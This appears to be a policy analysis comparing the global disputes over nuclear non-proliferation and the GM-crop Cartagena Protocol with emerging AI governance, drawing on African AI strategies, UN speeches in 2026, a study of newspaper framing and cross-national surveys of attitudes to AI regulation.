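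*Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026), a brief from an Indian defence institute, describes a deep divide over how to balance disarmament against peaceful energy. Much of the dispute over access is about how to read Article IV of the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement holds that a member with full safeguards should face no limits on nuclear imports. But the right in Article IV applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", and Robichaud explains that suppliers remain nervous because a state can build enrichment and reprocessing plants, obey every rule and end up "a screw's turn" from a weapon. The suppliers have a reasonable case on this point. The Movement's statements also give no count of refused exports, and cost alone keeps reactors out of many poor countries.

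The suppliers' treatment of India is much harder to defend. The group made full safeguards a condition of supply but later exempted India, which had refused to join the treaty and had tested a bomb. A country that had given up weapons in exchange for access could fairly ask what it had gained.

The complaint about disarmament is better supported. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, two decades after the treaty came into force. The United States and Russia have far fewer now, but their last treaty limiting strategic weapons expired in 2026 without a successor. The Non-Aligned Movement expressed grave concern about this at the review conference.

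Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about how to disarm but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft conclusions. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the deletions, including passages on no first use and the expansion of arsenals, and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five states to keep their weapons indefinitely.

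The conference then failed to agree on any conclusions, just as the previous two had. The immediate obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

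### How few states acquired the bomb

Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty argue that it has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963 and nine have them now, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Only North Korea has left the treaty, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

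These numbers have two possible explanations. The treaty may have stopped countries that wanted the bomb, or the countries that signed may not have wanted it. The second explanation fits Argentina and Brazil, which joined only after ending their weapons programmes in the move from military to civilian rule (Brookings, *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?*).

In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they took countries in particular years and paired each treaty member with a non-member that was similar on other measures, including its estimated chance of joining. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 percent for members and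 6.65 percent for non-members. Of 13 earlier studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no clear link.

The pairing can only use what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Robichaud also credits American and Soviet protection of allies, export controls, sanctions and air strikes with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and thinks a global norm against acquiring them may have mattered more than any of these measures. The treaty probably reduced the spread, since inspections made cheating riskier, but nobody can say by how much.

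### The Cartagena Protocol

In the dispute over GM crops, governments argued mainly about seed and grain that exporters were already selling. The Miami Group, made up of the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, exported farm goods and wanted few new rules on trade. Most developing countries negotiated together for precaution, and the European Union was closer to them than to the United States. Talks on the Cartagena Protocol collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Governments reached agreement in Montreal in January 2000, and the protocol took effect on 11 September 2003 (Schiff Hardin, 2021).

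The central device is advance informed agreement. An importing country gets to examine a living GM organism before the first shipment that anyone intends to release into its environment, which in practice mostly means seed for planting. The Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) contains the steps:

1. The exporting country notifies the importing government in writing and describes the organism, or makes the exporter do so.
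2. The importing government acknowledges the notice within 90 days.
3. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, it approves the import, prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. It must base a decision on a scientific risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for.
4. If it misses these deadlines, its silence does not count as consent.

Under the precaution clause, a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision" to avoid or reduce that harm. A government can refuse an organism without proving it dangerous, but it still has to assess the risk and give reasons, and the exporter can ask it to reconsider when new evidence appears.

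Exporters got a lighter rule for genetically modified grain that people or animals will eat. A country that approves such a crop for domestic use must post the decision on a shared website, the Biosafety Clearing-House, within 15 days. Other governments then have to notice it and decide under their own laws. A developing country without such a law can announce that it will assess the risk and decide within 270 days. Shipping papers need only state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms, and the members left more detailed requirements for later.

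Article 22 of the protocol also commits members to cooperate on training and institution-building in developing countries, but it does not set an amount of funding. The United States, which did the most to develop the crops, could not join the protocol because it never became a party to the parent Convention on Biological Diversity.

### Zambia in 2002

During a drought in southern Africa in 2002, more than two million Zambians needed food aid, and much of the maize offered came from the United States and was partly GM. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, calling it "poison". The government worried about health risks and about farmers planting whole kernels, which could spread modified genes into local maize and endanger exports to Europe. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted GM maize if it was milled, since milled maize cannot be planted. Zambia refused even milled maize, so concern about planting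 cannot explain the whole decision. Relief agencies had to find other grain, and how much harm the refusal did is still disputed.

The protocol was not yet in force, but it would have supported Zambia's right to refuse. It would have helped much less in making a good decision, since a country short of food can't wait 270 days for a risk assessment. Americans had already been eating GM maize for several years without evidence of harm. The precaution clause covers uncertainty about an import's possible harms and leaves the government to weigh the harm of going without the import.

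In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that European caution kept useful crops from African farmers. He argued that European aid, campaign groups and the fear of losing European customers led African governments to copy strict rules whose drawbacks rich, well-fed countries could bear. Cautious African exporters would have noticed that the EU approved no new GM crops from the late 1990s to 2004.

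Critics answer that companies designed most GM crops for large commercial farms and offered little to smallholders growing cassava or cowpea. The two early adopters also complicate the argument. South Africa began planting GM crops in the late 1990s even though it sold food to Europe, so European caution did not deter every exporter. Burkina Faso adopted insect-resistant cotton and harvests grew, but it later gave the cotton up because the fibres were too short. European caution probably delayed some crops that would have helped. The size of the loss can only be guessed, because it depends on which crops companies would have developed if African countries had been more open to GM crops.

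### Does a country's position follow the supply chain?

| | Nuclear energy | GM crops |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the technology | The weapon states and a few industrial exporters, from both Cold War blocs | Seed companies in rich countries, and farm exporters in the Americas and Australia |
| Who asked for limits | Mostly the holders, for everyone else | Mostly importers, for what exporters could send |
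| What the two sides exchanged | No weapons, and inspections, in return for peaceful technology and disarmament talks | Notice and information from exporters, in return for decisions based on risk assessment with set deadlines |
| What they delivered | Few new nuclear-armed states, restricted access and no disarmament by the five | A right to refuse seed, a weaker rule for grain and a promise of help without a budget |

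One hypothesis is that a country's place in the supply chain predicts its position better than its region does. Region is a poor predictor in both disputes. The Soviet Union founded the nuclear suppliers' group with the United States. Three Latin American countries sided with the United States on crops while Europe leaned towards the rest of the developing world, and in 2003 Argentina joined the United States and Canada in a trade case against the EU's halt on approvals. As a country developing its own nuclear technology, Argentina had stayed outside the NPT for decades, alongside Brazil and India, but as a grain exporter it opposed most of the developing world on crops.

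A country's place in the supply chain better explains how it frames a technology, but who would suffer the harm also matters. The United States led in both nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, yet it wanted strict limits on the first and few on the second, so leadership alone does not predict framing. A buyer of nuclear technology might one day threaten the seller or its allies, whereas most of the risk from a modified seed stays with the country that plants it. In both cases, governments asked for limits on what could hurt them and resisted limits on what they sold or hoped to build.

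Some countries still don't fit this pattern. European governments followed worried consumers on genetically modified crops, even though Europe had large seed and chemical companies of its own. France and West Germany wanted to sell nuclear technology more freely than the United States did, though all three were suppliers. On disarmament, a country's position depends on whether it has nuclear weapons. After the 2026 Review Conference, Ireland criticised the nuclear-weapon states on behalf of a group that also includes New Zealand, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, another mixed group, submitted joint proposals in its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). Its members include Japan, Germany, Chile, Nigeria and the Philippines.

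Two cases cannot confirm the hypothesis, especially since the addition about harm was drawn from them. Both are also well known because their disputes lasted so long, so this selection leaves out technologies that rich and poor countries regulated with little disagreement. Countries' positions on those technologies might follow neither region nor trade. Votes on autonomous weapons offer a new test of the hypothesis.

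### Where AI differs

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes and could bargain over technology they controlled. Private companies develop frontier AI, and *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that these companies have a commercial reason to spread it widely. That makes AI more like GM crops, where exporting governments mostly defended products their companies and farmers wanted to sell.

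AI also differs from uranium in that it can be copied. The nuclear system works partly because bomb fuel is scarce and hard to make. AI Frontiers sees no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them across borders on a large scale, and a finished model is software, so anyone who has it can copy it. Robichaud is more hopeful about chips because large clusters are easy to locate, but concedes that an observer can hardly tell what they are doing.

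Seeds copy themselves, so the Cartagena Protocol is a closer precedent for governing open-weight models. Under Article 25, a country that receives an illegal shipment can ask the country of origin to take it back or destroy it. This might work for a cargo of maize, but it would not work for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Protocol's advance notice rule depends on a shipment crossing a border, so it would not cover a clinic that uses a foreign model over the internet. A government could still borrow the rule that makes the exporter pay for the risk assessment, which would suit a regulator with few staff.

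The report on AI governance led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference recommends learning from the IAEA's combination of inspection and technical assistance. This combination would address both risk and capability concerns, but inspectors need to know what to look for. Robichaud observed in 2023 that people know what a reactor accident looks like and which materials lead to a bomb, while experts had not agreed on which AI activities are unsafe. Separating peaceful from military uses wouldn't resolve that question, since a civilian system could also escape control.

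Negotiators on AI also have less time. Robichaud is encouraged that weak nuclear rules grew stronger, but that took three decades and several shocks, including India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. Even the 270 days that the Cartagena Protocol allows for one decision would be long for AI, because a developer might well replace a model before a ministry had finished assessing it.

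## What official documents, speeches and newspapers emphasise

The nuclear and GM disputes left decades of treaty texts, votes and export rules that show where governments stood. The record on AI is much newer and consists largely of national strategies, speeches and press releases. Researchers have begun to measure what these texts emphasise. Their measurements can show how governments present AI in public, though a ministry may act quite differently from what its strategy promises.

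### African strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan read AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen African countries and the African Union. They also read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026.

Each strategy was judged on four points: its tone, how strongly it presents AI as a driver of development, how prominent safety and risk are, and how much it contains on institutions, monitoring and enforcement. The tone could be enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", meaning that the strategy treats AI as a development tool that needs managing.

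All fourteen documents scored high on development, but their safety scores varied widely:

| Safety score | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks, and Morocco's has a cautious tone. Senegal's and Egypt's strategies are enthusiastic and give little space to risk. All four scored high on development, so Morocco and Nigeria evidently didn't have to play down growth to discuss safety. The scale could hide a small trade-off, though, because countries with the same score may still differ slightly in how much they stressed growth.

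The same governments often emphasise different things in their speeches than in their strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety but its speeches scored low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Nigeria's safety score fell from high to medium in speeches, while South Africa's rose from medium to medium-high. Morocco's statements scored high on safety and were the only ones in the sample to score below high on development.

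Iluobe and Selvan also distinguish "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural risks include the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Almost all the safety language they found concerns proximate risks. They argue that this is because a privacy violation has an identifiable victim and fits the work of an existing regulator, and because politicians are themselves targets of deepfakes. They also see structural risks as more diffuse and uncertain, and harder to turn into specific policies.

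The claim that structural risks are nearly absent is strongest for loss of control and less secure for power and dependency. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism and the power of large platforms as problems, and both are close to the structural risks that Iluobe and Selvan describe. Iluobe and Selvan nonetheless cite Kenya as an example of attention to near-term harm. Another reader could reasonably have scored the strategy differently.

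The sample is also small. It has 35 statements from eleven speakers, about three each, so one speech at an investment forum could decide a country's score. Iluobe and Selvan rejected computer methods for sorting the texts because the collection was too small and mixed. They scored the documents by hand and report no check on whether a second reader would agree. They also left out some material because of language and translation problems, which may have affected French- and Arabic-speaking countries most.

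Another weakness of strategies is that they describe what governments hope to do. Thirteen of the fourteen scored "substantive" for institutional detail, and only Mauritania's scored lower. Yet Iluobe and Selvan think the safety language in these documents probably exceeds what the institutions behind them can deliver. The sample also does not represent the continent, since most African states have no AI strategy.

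Iluobe and Selvan scored no Western documents, which is the largest gap for a comparison between the West and the Global South. They acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance. The fair Western match for Senegal's strategy would be a plan for investment and growth, not a law such as the EU's AI Act, which would surely score high on safety. The European Commission published such a plan in 2025, the AI Continent Action Plan, which deals largely with computing power, data and skills. The American government's AI Action Plan of the same year has "Winning the Race" in its title. Both would probably get high development scores too. The African results show that these governments put development first, but finding out whether they do so more than Western governments would require scoring African, European and American plans on the same scale.

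### A Chinese typology of the Global South

Why do countries that all want development differ so much in other respects? Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, start from what a government is able to do. They work at Fudan University in Shanghai and wrote for the World AI Conference held there in July 2026. They first place countries in one of three tiers of capability, using data on infrastructure, research, investment, skills and regulation. They then ask what each government's strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships put first. Combining the two gives four main types:

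- **Development-first** countries have low to medium capability and want AI mainly for farming, health, education and public services. Most African Union members belong here, including Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal.
- **Rule-balancing** countries have medium capability and prefer flexible regional guidelines to strict law. The main examples are in Southeast Asia, such as Malaysia and Indonesia.
- **Sovereignty-shaping** countries have medium-high capability and want their own computing infrastructure, models and rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the leading cases.
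- **External-embedding** countries have weak capability and take rules largely from the EU, UNESCO or regional organisations. Cai and Guan put most Pacific and Caribbean states here, along with Costa Rica.

Cai and Guan stress that putting development first does not mean indifference to risk. In their view, governments with few resources judge that adopting expensive compliance rules too early would leave less room for innovation. They also warn that the types describe a country's main policy at one moment, and that one government may follow Europe on data protection while relying on foreign companies for infrastructure.

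A country's type does not predict how much attention its government gives to safety. Nigeria and Senegal are both development-first, but Iluobe and Selvan scored Nigeria's strategy high on safety and Senegal's low. Egypt, which Cai and Guan count as sovereignty-shaping, also scored low. Capability may explain what a country can realistically ask for, but not why two countries with similar means write different strategies.

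The scheme also leaves little room for a poor country that wants safety for its own reasons. Cai and Guan classify a government with weak capability that puts safety first as external-embedding, which makes its interest in safety look borrowed. Costa Rica fits this category badly because it has experienced ransomware and made its own proposal for common rules.

The typology's origin matters for its recommendations. Cai and Guan argue that inclusive governance depends more on "capability provision" than on formal representation. That suits China, which offers developing countries open models and digital infrastructure but does not want the Security Council's permanent membership opened to every country with a claim. The argument may still be right, since a delegate can do little without technical staff.

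Cai and Guan treat China as separate from the countries they study, even though their government calls it a natural member of the Global South. They describe the United States, the EU and China as three sources of outside rules, and they have no "high" tier because virtually no country in the South approaches the American or Chinese level. Their analysis would not work if it counted China as part of the South.

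### The General Debate of September 2026

National leaders speak at the UN General Assembly each September. In 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). AI came up in more speeches than climate change or human rights. Peace still came first, as Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports.

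The count measures attention but not framing, because a leader who promised better schools and one who warned of disaster are counted the same way. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects positions from that week, including these seven. Pakistan's comes from the Security Council meeting on AI, and the other six come from the General Debate.

| Country | What its representative said | Closest framing |
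|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | It refuses to surrender its "technological future to paranoia" | Capability |
| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models | Capability |
| DR Congo | The digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide"; a capacity-building fund should help | Capability |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, limited liability for companies that use AI agents, and tax incentives | Capability, through private companies |
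| Pakistan | Calls to slow frontier AI deserve attention, but slowing must not become gatekeeping | Both |
| Barbados | Every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules | Either |
| Türkiye | The UN should have a convention on AI | Either, depending on its contents |

Jahangir and Hendrix picked a few memorable lines, so the table shows the range of positions but not how common each one is. It also shows that whether a country counts as part of the Global South can depend on the definition. UN Trade and Development's definition includes Türkiye, but the Böll Stiftung's excludes it because it is a member of the OECD.

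Nigeria's full speech, published in Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), is milder than its line about paranoia, which sounds like a rejection of the whole risk-focused framing. Nigeria compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and accepts that people could use AI to wage war. It then invites the world to work with its young people. This covers both the misuse of AI and the failure to use it where it could help, but leaves out loss of control, since a knife cannot act on its own. The speech is also a poor guide to Nigeria's written policy, which has one of the two highest safety scores in Iluobe and Selvan's sample.

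Capability-focused governments may want either a larger or smaller role for the state. Argentina and DR Congo both want more AI, but disagree about who should provide it. President Javier Milei objected that government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund and the UN Dialogue. Argentina's position is closer to Washington's than to the South Centre's programme of public finance and mandatory technology transfer.

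Pakistan accepted much of the argument about AI's risks but also warned against restricting access. At the Security Council, its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, on the condition that a few countries or companies not end up controlling access. He also called for human control, warned of misinformation and cyberattacks, and supported a China-led initiative for cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology must not become "another facet of ongoing arms race". In November, Pakistan asked the Security Council for limits on military AI and insisted that humans alone control decisions about nuclear weapons (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms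 race* (2026)).

The contrast between Pakistan and India fits the pattern from nuclear energy and GM crops, where governments asked for limits on technologies that could hurt them and resisted limits on those they hoped to build. India has a much larger technology industry and defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Pakistan has good reason to fear AI in the weapons of India, its stronger neighbour and rival. The two countries share a region, so region cannot explain the difference. These are only two countries, however, and Pakistan made its strongest statements in a forum devoted to security.

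Several governments cared most about who writes the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted rules that every state could help shape, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in them. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that DR Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". South Africa and DR Congo both linked AI to the minerals they mine, which give them bargaining power.

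This demand for a say in the rules belongs to neither framing, because a country that had one might ask for cheaper computing power or for stricter tests on frontier models. A researcher who had to label every speech "risk" or "capability" would miss the demand, or would count it as capability simply because a developing country made it.

Western governments disagreed at least as sharply in the same week, and Norway was closer to Türkiye than to the United States on whether AI needs international rules. Finland and Norway launched an appeal, backed by 22 leaders, for testing frontier models before deployment and for independent evaluation. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes a call for binding measures, based on a warning that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. Two days later Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue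 on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump had called worries about AI risk a "hoax".

### Newspapers in four regions

People may think the West worries more about AI partly because of Western newspapers. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 came up in the same searches but were about other topics, and served as a comparison.

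Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the moral of each article and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted an article's moral as cautionary if at least one keyword was on a list of thirteen, which includes risk, safety and privacy but also milder words such as trust and fairness. When people checked the keywords for 100 articles, they found 96 percent of GPT-4o's and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

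North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, in effect comparing articles within the same category (negative, neutral or positive). It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they removed. The difference from the Middle East disappeared, while smaller differences from China and India remained.

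Gemini and GPT-4o classified the articles differently. For North American articles and one version of the instructions, the published regression implies that Gemini labelled about 65 percent as having a cautionary moral and GPT-4o about 48 percent. This gap is nearly as large as the unadjusted difference between North America and China. Both models still found more caution in North America, so the comparison between regions is more reliable than any estimate of how cautious newspapers are overall.

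Piper and Pearman conclude that general negativity in North American news accounts for much of the gap. The adjustment alone can't establish this, because the instructions asked the models whether each story portrayed *AI* positively, negatively or neutrally. If an American reporter fears AI and writes a negative article about it, the models mark the article as negative, and the adjustment then removes some of the worry it was supposed to isolate. The 5.0 points may therefore understate how much more worry about AI itself appears in North American newspapers.

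The comparison articles provide a better test. Here are the estimated shares of articles with negative sentiment:

| | North America | Other three regions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% | 18–20 |
| Comparison articles | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% | 16–26 |

North American newspapers were more negative than the others by about the same amount whether or not an article was about AI, and they covered AI somewhat less negatively than the other subjects. If they were especially fearful of AI, the difference should have been clearly larger in the first row. However, the models also rated AI's portrayal in the comparison articles, where AI barely appeared, so those ratings may reflect the general tone of the story instead.

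American and Canadian readers see more caution about AI, but much of it probably comes from newspapers that are more negative about most things. This weakens, but does not disprove, the claim that the West worries more about AI specifically. The sample also does not represent the West as a whole, because it contains three American newspapers, one Canadian and none from Europe. It has none from Africa or Latin America either. China is represented by Hong Kong's South China Morning Post and the state-owned China Daily, which has an incentive to write about progress and cooperation.

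The tone of coverage also varied by subject. In North America, articles about AI were most negative when they dealt with politics, and tended to be negative about law, media and entertainment. They were generally positive about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance. An American reader could find a hopeful article about AI in hospitals beside an alarmed one about AI in elections, much as an African strategy can promise better clinics and warn of disinformation.

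## What surveys and consultations show

Surveys find that people in North America and Europe are less excited and more nervous about AI than people in much of the rest of the world. The surveys don't show that people who are excited about AI object to rules. When made to choose, respondents in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred rules for safety to rules for innovation, though less strongly than respondents in Britain, Germany and the United States.

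### Hopes and fears

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together several large international polls, including Ipsos's yearly AI Monitor survey, which questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 59 percent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Fifty-three percent said these products excited them, and 52 percent said the products made them nervous. These shares total more than 100 percent, so some people must have felt both.

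People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half of them were nervous. People in most North American and European countries were less excited and more nervous. But opinion can change quickly. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year while excitement rose by 2. All of these answers are more than a year and a half old, so opinion may have changed since.

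More than 60 percent of respondents in Nigeria, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67 percent in the United States and 68 percent in Canada expected it to eliminate jobs. Since Japan and South Korea are outside the Global South, the United States and Canada look like the exceptions.

### Who answers an online survey

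The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80 percent of employees said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. The Nigerian figure is unlikely to hold for the country's whole workforce, because the survey was online and, as Stanford HAI points out, its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the general population. Data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with higher AI use in richer countries.

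The researchers report that the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. The adjustment makes it fairer to compare a Nigerian graduate with a German one, but it doesn't show what a Nigerian farmer who never goes online thinks. If 40 percent of a country's adults are online and 80 percent of them say they are excited about AI, that group makes up 32 percent of all adults. The national figure could then be anywhere from 32 percent, if nobody offline is excited, to 92 percent, if everybody offline is, and a larger online sample would not narrow that range.

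People in some countries agree more readily with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which can also distort the results. In the Melbourne survey, about 85 to 90 percent of Indian respondents said their employer supported AI strategy, AI training and responsible use, which is high enough to suggest that some were agreeing out of habit. This is a reason to give more weight to questions that force a choice between two options.

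### Support for rules

In the AI Monitor, 79 percent of respondents said companies should have to disclose their use of AI. This view was common in all 30 countries, and people can hold it while being excited about AI products.

The same survey asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Southeast Asia, with 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia, and lowest in the United States, at 31 percent. This might explain part of the difference in mood, because people find a new technology less frightening if they expect competent supervision. The trust figures could also reflect how freely people criticise their government in a survey.

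Small changes in question wording greatly affect survey results. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in spring 2025 whether they trusted their country to regulate AI *effectively*, 44 percent did. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. The EU's lead is somewhat inflated because some of the countries surveyed are members, though Greeks and Italians were among those who trusted it least.

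A poll that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google seems at first to show that people put innovation ahead of rules. Stanford HAI reports that of about 21,000 adults polled in 21 countries in September and October 2025, 58 percent thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, and 41 percent to protect industries through regulation. The share choosing innovation was largest in Nigeria, at 71 percent, and smallest in India (46 percent) and South Africa (47 percent), the only other African country polled.

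The question is lopsided because one option offers medical progress and the other offers protection for industries, which many people would reject even if they wanted strict safety tests. Google also has an interest in the answer because it sells AI.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a better test. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, at least 2,000 in each country. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed at random in three ways:

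- the aim was either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules;
- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both. Because the proposals' features varied at random, the researchers could isolate each feature's effect on the choice.

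Safety had the largest effect. Proposals aimed at safety won roughly 56 percent of the time, against 44 percent for those aimed at innovation. This gap of about 12 percentage points understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, the figures imply that about 60 percent of choices went to safety and 40 percent to innovation.

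The table compares the six countries that appear in this study and in both Ipsos polls.

| | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly | Put advances through AI innovation ahead of protecting industries | Preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 53% | Among the strongest |
| Britain | 39% | 54% | Among the strongest |
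| Germany | 49% | 63% | Among the strongest |
| Brazil | 48% | 62% | Somewhat weaker |
| South Africa | 55% | 47% | Somewhat weaker |
| India | 65% | 46% | Modest |

Respondents in India were the most favourable to regulation in the Google poll but the least concerned with putting safety first in the experiment. German respondents showed nearly the reverse pattern. Respectable surveys can therefore be cited to show either that Indians are relaxed about AI or that they are worried about it.

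In China, the preference for safety was too weak to distinguish from chance. Yet Chinese respondents, along with the British and Americans, were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI. Support was lowest in South Africa and India, though still substantial. People can therefore support regulation without putting safety first, and some Chinese respondents may well expect the state to regulate AI in order to develop it faster.

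The countries also divided differently on the other two choices. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authorities to write the rules. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg link these last three results to weaker states, since people may prefer other rule-makers when they doubt their government can manage a complex technology. The Ipsos poll complicates this explanation, because Indians trusted their government on AI far more than Americans did.

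Brazilian, German, Indian, South African and British respondents preferred international rules to national ones. Respondents in the two AI powers did not, with Americans showing no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferring national rules. As in the nuclear and GM disputes, a country's place in the supply chain seems to matter more here than its region.

None of the experiment's proposals aimed at wider access to AI, which is an important gap for the debate between the two framings. "Technological innovation" is a goal for countries that develop AI, so a South African who wanted affordable AI in public clinics had no proposal to choose. The three subjects are also likely to worry people, who can easily picture a machine that takes their job, watches them or shoots at them. Proposals about medicine or farming might have produced a weaker preference for safety.

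The sample may, however, have understated how much Indians and South Africans care about safety. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred safety less strongly than others did. The researchers set quotas for education, but a commercial panel includes only people who join it, so well-off people may still have been overrepresented. This is a guess based on an exploratory comparison, and poorer people who are offline might differ from those who are online.

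Lundgren and Tallberg find that the US government's emphasis on innovation, markets and national rules fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans. Another 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI cites, asked Americans whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Forty-one percent said not far enough and 27 percent said too far, and the first group was larger in every state. In many states, more than a third were unsure. The US government's position at the UN is therefore poor evidence of what Americans think about AI, and there is no reason to treat a speech by an African or Asian minister as better evidence of public opinion in that minister's country.

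### What people do with their worries

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. But worry can also have the opposite effect when the AI is military.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents were asked about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three not, in which AI would advise people, act with a human involved or act by itself. Support fell as the AI gained independence, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China.

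Belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor of support for military AI overall. But people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. People who think a dangerous technology is coming anyway may want their own army to have it. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

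The survey included nobody in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so it can't show whether these regions differ from the West. But it weakens the assumption that fear of AI leads people to want less of it. A government that hears warnings about powerful AI might respond by seeking its own.

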